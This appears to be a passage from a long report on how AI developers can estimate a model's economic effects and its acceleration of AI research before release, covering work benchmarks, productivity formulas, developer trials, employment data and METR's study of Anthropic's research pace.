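Developers publish scores on work tests at launch as evidence that customers will find a model useful. Kan, Megalaa and Patel note that GDPval and tests derived from it still appear in announcements of major models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI promises "a step change in professional work" on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra and lists results on several work tests, but not on GDPval. The model scored 41.4% on one of them, AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model.

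Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a release threshold for economic advantage, so even a perfect score on these tests would not by itself trigger safeguards or a delay. It would also be hard to set a sensible threshold using today's scores. If a law had required a delay for any model that matched professionals on half of a test's tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 would have been just below the limit on GDPval in autumn 2025, while no model would have been close to it on the Remote Labor Index. Small changes in a test's set-up could also have determined whether a model crossed the limit. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points, mostly by telling it to check its formatting, and a similar gain would have taken Opus 4.1 over the limit. A developer could have avoided the delay by leaving that instruction out.

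### From deliverables to jobs

Before release, these tests can show whether a model produces a particular kind of deliverable at a given quality and cost, and can reveal work it cannot yet do. If a model cannot produce a usable animation with good tools and plenty of time, it probably won't replace animators soon. A high score is harder to interpret because the tests omit several things that determine the economic effect.

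The Remote Labor Index includes a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed set of projects. This measure doesn't account for how demand changes as prices fall. If architectural drawings became much cheaper, some clients would ask for ten designs instead of one, and others would commission drawings for the first time. Freelance architects could end up with less work or more, and autoflation would be the same in either case.

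Liability for mistakes can also reduce a model's economic advantage. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, that is nearly 2% of everything it produced. OpenAI estimated that a professional using GPT-5 would save about $55 on a task that normally costs $361, but it did not count the cost of such mistakes. If reviewers missed half of them, the saving would disappear once the average missed mistake cost more than about $6,000. Professionals make serious mistakes too, and OpenAI did not measure how often. But a firm also has to consider who will be responsible, and may keep a qualified person on every project for that reason alone.

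Both large tests also exclude most work that requires coordination. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require teamwork or discussion with the client. *READY or Not* (2026) observes that existing tests mainly measure whether a system gets work done and how well, although newer ones have begun to examine other aspects of running it in a business.

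Finally, much of a job produces no deliverable. A claims clerk might calm an angry customer, notice that two claims look suspiciously alike, or train a new colleague. OpenAI's selection rule allowed up to 40% of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, to be non-digital. By OpenAI's count, the 220 published tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or about 14%. A model that performs well on the published tasks may well be able to do many of the O*NET tasks they leave out, but an employer would have to try it on them to find out.

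## From task scores to labor substitution

Several steps separate a model's score on sample insurance claims from a fall in the number of claims clerks employed. Developers can measure the early steps before release, but the later ones depend on employers and their customers.

### A hundred claims clerks

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks, and a new model can do tasks that take up 40% of their time. An occupational test can show this before release, at least for the tasks it samples.

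The insurer then has to work out which tasks the model can do more cheaply than a clerk. That depends partly on the insurer's own costs for checking, mistakes and old software, which the developer doesn't know. Suppose the model is worth using on half the tasks it can do, and that half takes up 20% of the clerks' time. If the model halves the time those tasks take, the insurer saves 10% of its clerks' hours. A trial before release could estimate the time saved on each task, but not whether the insurer will sign a contract next month or in five years.

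Saved hours don't always lead to job cuts. If the number of claims stays the same and the insurer has no other use for its clerks, it needs ten fewer clerks. But it might have them investigate more of the suspicious claims, or the clerks might work at an easier pace. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some data are based on the assumption that people use all the time they save productively.

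A company that uses AI to save labor may end up needing more workers if it also lowers its prices. Suppose a translation agency with 100 translators saves 10% of its hours, cuts its prices and gets 15% more orders. It now needs 0.9 × 115, or about 104 translators. Nobody can predict those extra orders by testing the model. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found that the gains from AI came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs (*AI, Productivity, and Work*, 2026).

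A firm that needs fewer people might not lay anyone off. If it stops replacing clerks who leave, the people it would have hired lose out, but they don't appear in any layoff announcement.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists often use a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving.

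If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that account for 10% of GDP, the economy can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources.

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to predict AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, because nobody had a comparable figure for language models. In early trials with call-center workers and writers, AI saved an average of 27% of labor costs. Labor makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the overall cost saving was 14.4%. The predicted gain is

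0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the whole decade.

*AI Economics* (2026) separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the share of those where using it is cost-effective. Varying them separately shows how much each one matters:

| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those where firms use it | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
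| Twice the cost saving | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| AI can affect half of all tasks | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Very low adoption | 20% | 5% | 14.4% | 0.14% |
| High adoption | 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| High values throughout | 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% |

Adoption matters most because it is the hardest input to know in advance, although the formula weights all inputs equally, so doubling any of them doubles the result. With perfect tests and trials, a developer could determine which tasks the model can do and roughly how much it saves on each. The gain could still be 0.14% or 2.3%, a sixteenfold difference, depending on how many firms use the model and for what. Adoption depends on the model's price and reliability, but also on wages, regulation and the age of a firm's software. Acemoglu's estimate also assumes that firms will automate a task within ten years if doing so is profitable.

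The formula predicts productivity, not labor substitution. With Acemoglu's inputs, AI saves 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27, or about 1.2%, of the economy's labor. The calculation doesn't show whether the people who did that work lose their jobs, move to other tasks or produce more.

### Replies from people who expect more

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the first draft of Acemoglu's paper, points out how small the draft's predicted gain is: 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The post's author would have found an increase of 0.71 percentage points plausible, apparently in each year's growth, which would add up to more than 7% over a decade. Acemoglu lowered his estimate further, to less than 0.55%, arguing that the early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many later tasks will depend on context and have no clear measure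 of success.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the estimate leaves out what may be AI's most important effects, especially on research, and that productivity growth could double if more fields could make discoveries with computing power. This is a strong objection to treating 0.66% as a forecast of AI's total effect, since even half a percentage point of extra growth a year would add about 5% over a decade, several times what Acemoglu expected from cheaper tasks. But it doesn't help a developer estimate a model's economic effect before release, because the developer would have to predict how much faster chemists and engineers will make discoveries and how soon firms will use them.

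Models have also improved greatly since the trials that Acemoglu relied on. Newer trials can update the estimated cost saving, but such trials have become harder to run.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR's early 2025 trial tested whether AI saved time in one occupation. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, yet the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may therefore overstate the savings by a wide margin.

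METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on a task that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

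It had also become harder to measure how long each task took, because some developers did something else while they waited for an AI agent to finish. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from newer models as material.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, in which more people might follow the rules, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

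A developer preparing a release can avoid part of this problem by comparing the new model with the previous one, since nobody then has to work without AI. This comparison measures what the release adds, which is what the developer has to weigh, but it is less informative about AI's total effect on employment.

### Can training compute predict a worker's speed?

Experiments that compare many models come closest to forecasting a model's effect on productivity before release. If workers' speed rises predictably with the computation used in training, a developer could estimate the gain from a new model before any worker has tried it.

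In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work either with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model made them 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the exercise with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using 13 models. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Expert graders scored the results, and good work earned double pay. Participants with a model earned 81.3% more per minute before bonuses than those without one. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8%.

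The link to training compute was weaker. Ten times as much compute was associated with about 6% less time, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time even if compute had no effect. The translators' gain was about twice as large, so a developer couldn't safely apply an estimate from one occupation to another.

The quality of the work people did with a model did not rise with the model's compute. On tasks that required only analysis and writing, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.52. People with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Someone who forecast the gain from the models' own scores would have wrongly expected people's work to improve with every new model.

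This result could also encourage labor substitution, because an employer that sees staff making good drafts worse has a reason to remove them from the process if it trusts the model enough. The trial doesn't show how many employers would do so. The trial also understates what current agents can do, because participants had only a chat window with limited tools. Gains on tasks that required several steps in other software were not clearly different from zero.

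Merali then put the results into Acemoglu's formula. After five more years of progress at 8% a year, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it. Multiplying that 175% by the 19.9% of tasks that AI can affect and by labor's 57% share of costs gives a gain of about 20% over the decade, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

Two choices account for much of the difference. Merali treated the 175% rise in productivity as a cost saving, but a worker who is 2.75 times as productive cuts the labor cost of a task by 64%. Using 64% reduces the gain from 20% to about 7%. Merali also assumed that automation would be profitable for every task AI can affect, because running a model costs so much less than a professional's wages. Using Acemoglu's adoption share of 23% instead reduces the gain to 1.7%. So the same experiment supports a forecast of 20%, 7% or 1.7%, and the drop from 7%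 to 1.7% comes entirely from the adoption share, which the experiment did not measure.

### How many firms use AI?

Adoption is hard to measure even after release. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI according to Census Bureau data, while about 41% of respondents in a survey of individuals used generative AI for work. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses used AI.

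These figures can all be right, because employees may use a chatbot that their firm never bought, and a count of firms gives a small firm the same weight as a large one. A firm also counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its claims department around a model or has one manager who edits emails with it. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and found that measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive.

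For the formula, the share of work done with AI is more useful than the share of firms using it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that AI was used for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Acemoglu had expected firms to automate 4.6% of tasks over ten years. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because using AI for a task is much less than automating it and the figures may weight tasks differently. But the comparison suggests that use is spreading faster than Acemoglu assumed, even though the effect on national output is still hard to find.

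Developers have their own usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they involve. This shows what people ask the model to do, but not whether their employers then hire fewer people.

### Layoffs, hiring and young workers

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, by the bank Goldman Sachs's count, employers attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while data center construction employed 319,000 more people than the normal trend would suggest. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The layoff count covers only cuts that companies publicly blamed on AI, and the construction jobs may disappear when the buildings are finished, according to *高盛AI报告* (CFi.CN, 2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site.

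*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the layoff count averages about 5,000 a month but was only about 1,200 in October. Unfilled vacancies probably matter more. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI slowed American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The bank says the true effect was probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully count jobs that AI created.

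The effects look largest for people starting their careers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Employers can avoid hiring a junior programmer much more easily than they can dismiss a senior one.

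In an earlier study from Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official payroll records. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by 2024, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. The payroll records are excellent evidence of earnings, but they cover a period before agents could do much work on their own.

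In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts still saw no economy-wide relationship between exposure to AI and employment, though companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply (Fortune, 2025). A year later, with more data, the bank did see an effect in a narrow set of occupations that includes marketing, graphic design and customer service. In their review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) describe the labor market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed, and expect most of the transition to come later.

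### Revenue, and forecasts that were too low

Employment data take months to arrive and longer to interpret, but a developer knows its own sales almost immediately. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI probably get more from it. By Todd's figures, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year.

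Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be very different from what they gain. Todd expects prices to be below the value of the service because open-weight models compete with paid ones. A price war could cut revenue even as AI use rose. Also, some customers are experimenting and will cancel, and others pay for entertainment. Acemoglu's 0.66% would be worth about $220 billion a year in today's American economy. By July 2026, customers around the world were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year. This spending shows strong demand, but not how much labor the customers saved.

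In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and concluded that most people's forecasts had been too low. Superforecasters had predicted that the two companies' combined annual revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed that level by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters but also underestimated the pace of progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

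Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate than forecasts about capability. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Even people who badly underestimated what models would be able to do could be right about jobs, which is hard to explain if test scores lead quickly to labor substitution. A forecaster who had known the 2026 scores in advance might well have predicted far more unemployment than there was. The effect may only be delayed, though, so this record is weak evidence about the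 next few years.

### Why the cause stays in dispute

Economists have years of data on how AI is used, but they still disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated, partly because companies choose which reasons to give for job cuts. A firm that has lost customers may tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI, while another may replace staff with AI and not mention it. According to CFi.CN, companies have recently cited AI much less often and blamed market and economic conditions instead. That could mean that AI is replacing fewer people, or that blaming it has become unpopular.

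Researchers also lack a comparison group, because ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once. They usually compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, but these differ in other ways too. Demand for programmers, for example, may fall because technology companies are spending their money on data centers. People also move between occupations. When a young programmer retrains as an electrician, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one, so the gap between them widens even though total employment hasn't changed.

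Hiring also depends on the supply of workers, so weak hiring looks less like a sign of automation when few additional people are looking for work. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that American job creation and labor force growth were both near zero over the previous year.

Spending on AI can hide the job losses AI causes. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would have looked like without the data center boom. Building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI raised unemployment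 by a smaller amount, 0.1 points. If both estimates are roughly right, AI has reduced unemployment overall while putting some people out of work, and the national rate alone would not show either effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether productivity statistics show gains from AI. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Imas began to see AI's effect in the national figures in March 2026, after a large upward revision. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Complementary investment makes the question harder to settle, because a firm still reorganizing may look less productive than it will be.

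The largest effects on employment may also arrive when they are hardest to identify. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects little hiring or firing for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Skeptics in that article reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, in which case many of the layoffs may never come. If Briggs is right, a model released today could lead to job losses in a recession several years from now, when falling demand would explain many of the same layoffs.

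## Research acceleration inside the laboratories

Unlike a model's other economic and strategic effects, research acceleration can be partly measured before release, because an AI company can use the model in its own research first. The company has records of how much code each engineer produces, which tasks staff hand to the model, and how its next models score on tests. No finance ministry has comparable records for insurers or law firms.

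Part of a model's effect on research appears only later, in the models that the research produces. Suppose a company's engineers start using a new model in March. The model they build with its help may not finish training until the summer, and by then the company may have released the earlier one. Until then, the company mostly sees activity, such as code written and tasks finished. To measure the pace of progress, it needs scores from several models over many months, and the result describes the laboratory as a whole, not the one model it is deciding whether to release.

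### A doubling of the pace

Developers set thresholds for research acceleration because a model that speeds up AI research brings the next model sooner, and that model may speed up research even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers must not allow this without human oversight while they are unsure how to make models behave as intended.

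*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two conditions of Anthropic's current threshold. First, overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level is much higher, at five times the 2024 pace.

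No single test can show that a company has reached such a threshold. Someone has to choose a unit of progress and a baseline period, then work out how much of any acceleration AI caused. Tests of particular research tasks have also become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best ones had saturated, meaning models scored too high to be told apart. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

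### Asking the staff

The easiest way to measure research acceleration is to ask researchers how much a model helps them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, and it cited a survey of staff who used the model.

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR's own research, including its early 2025 developer trial, had shown how unreliable such answers can be. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that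 conclusion on other evidence.

Later answers varied widely. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, some staff estimated an acceleration of as much as 12 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave these polls little weight because the staff had not deliberated much. Surveys are quick enough to run before a release, but answers this far apart cannot show whether a company's acceleration is above or below twofold.

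### Eight times as much code

Companies can count code without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

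In July 2026, Kwa estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. Researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues, so eight times the code does not produce eight times the research. Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that requires more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of M^β. For researchers who used to spend half their time coding, that is

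8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Overall progress increases by less, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays the same, the increase in the pace of progress is

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8.

By this formula, AI would double the pace only if each researcher produced about 3.5 times as much as before. In April 2026, Anthropic said its acceleration was "well short" of a doubling caused by AI. Kwa's result of 1.8 is also below two, though not by much.

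One objection is that work other than coding might be a bottleneck. In the strictest case, each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, researchers who used to code half the time could do twice as much of everything else, and would need only twice as much code. Since code at Anthropic increased eightfold, Kwa rules out a bottleneck this strict.

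A milder bottleneck makes surprisingly little difference. In one of Kwa's examples, researchers write code 23 times as fast, cut coding from 50% to 17% of their day, and spend the saved time on other work. Their output rises to 2.75 times its previous level. Kwa finds that this multiple stays within about 3% of 2.83 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

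The calculation is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding and to the value of the extra lines. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers added more lines when they could use AI, and Kwa's very rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. If that applied to Anthropic's figures, useful code would have increased about 4.4 times. Putting other values into Kwa's formulas gives the following results:

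| Time spent coding before AI | Increase in useful code | Increase in a researcher's output | Increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 30% | 8 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 8 times | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

Kwa doubts that longer programs explain most of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output per person still more than tripled over the next two quarters.

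Code that is barely useful is a harder problem. METR staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check, which nobody would have done by hand. AI might speed up this kind of work more than 20 times while producing code worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also write more code because they enjoy working with AI, whereas Kwa's model assumes that they divide their time to maximize research. The model may also understate the gain, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI sped up other work by 1.3 times, researchers' output would rise by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.8.

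After weighing these points, Kwa estimates that coding agents have raised researchers' output at Anthropic by about 2.5 times, but adds that others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates by using data it already has to check how researchers spend their time and what the extra code does.

Kwa also identifies a weakness in a threshold that counts only AI's contribution. If Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI's contribution rose to a factor of two, progress would be about five times as fast by the time the company reached the threshold.

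### Research tasks that agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

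These tasks come from OpenAI's own research, so they avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. But the researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if they gave agents harder work as models improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks to avoid.

A higher completion rate may not speed up a project much if a person still has to write the difficult code.

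OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This shows that its researchers have adopted AI heavily, though it doesn't measure their progress. A developer cannot know in advance whether outside customers will adopt a model as heavily.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish measures of the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Outsiders could compare laboratories more easily if all of them used the same definitions.

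### Training loss and capability scores

A company can also measure the models that its research produces. The earliest measure is pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the better it predicts, the lower its loss. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Developers know a model's loss long before release. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan describes a proposal under which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

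Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but it misses everything a model learns in the second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
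| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models and still scores 12 points below o3.

Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not the numbers themselves. A developer could also change its loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

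A capability index reflects both stages of training, and its slope, in points per year, can measure the pace of progress. But the slope depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's. Todd would give more weight to Anthropic's index because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. A company that wanted to know whether its models were improving in general might prefer Epoch's.

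### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also saw forecasts of a future model's results. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

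METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date let METR place models that were never released on the same timeline as public ones.

Reviews before a release are usually much shorter. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access to the model. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and one interview. A review that short fits into a release schedule, but it gives METR little opportunity to investigate how the pace of research has changed over a year.

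In the longer study, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

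The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that AECI measures performance on tasks with checkable answers and may not reflect progress on less well-defined work.

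METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work on their own.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if the information describes how to speed up AI research. But without that evidence, readers can't check the strongest part of METR's case. Even with full access, METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

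### Other reasons for a steeper line

Some readers accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the cause. One is nostalgebraist (2024), whose running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, now includes a comment on METR's findings. Progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic then got the same boost from reasoning that OpenAI had already had. If coding agents had caused an additional doubling, the best models in the industry should now be improving at four times the original pace, and they are not.

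This is a serious objection, and it could also explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers. AI may still have contributed, because Anthropic could have benefited from both reasoning and coding agents at about the same time. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

Another possibility is a single large jump in capability. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, which were much stronger than its previous ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at that point and found that the data also fit a slope afterwards that was 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with lasting acceleration.

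The argument in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) depends on scores for unreleased models. With only the public models, one could defensibly say that Mythos was a jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that reading. An outside analyst could therefore have used every public score correctly and still missed the acceleration.

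Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay points out that another researcher's preferred explanation appears in METR's report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Training takes time, and researchers need to learn how to use a new model well, so dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a model's effect appears in its successors' scores. On that view, an earlier model, Opus 4.5, would have had to start an acceleration that began before researchers had access to Mythos. A developer preparing to release a model would find it very hard to tell how much of the laboratory's acceleration that model had caused.

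### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

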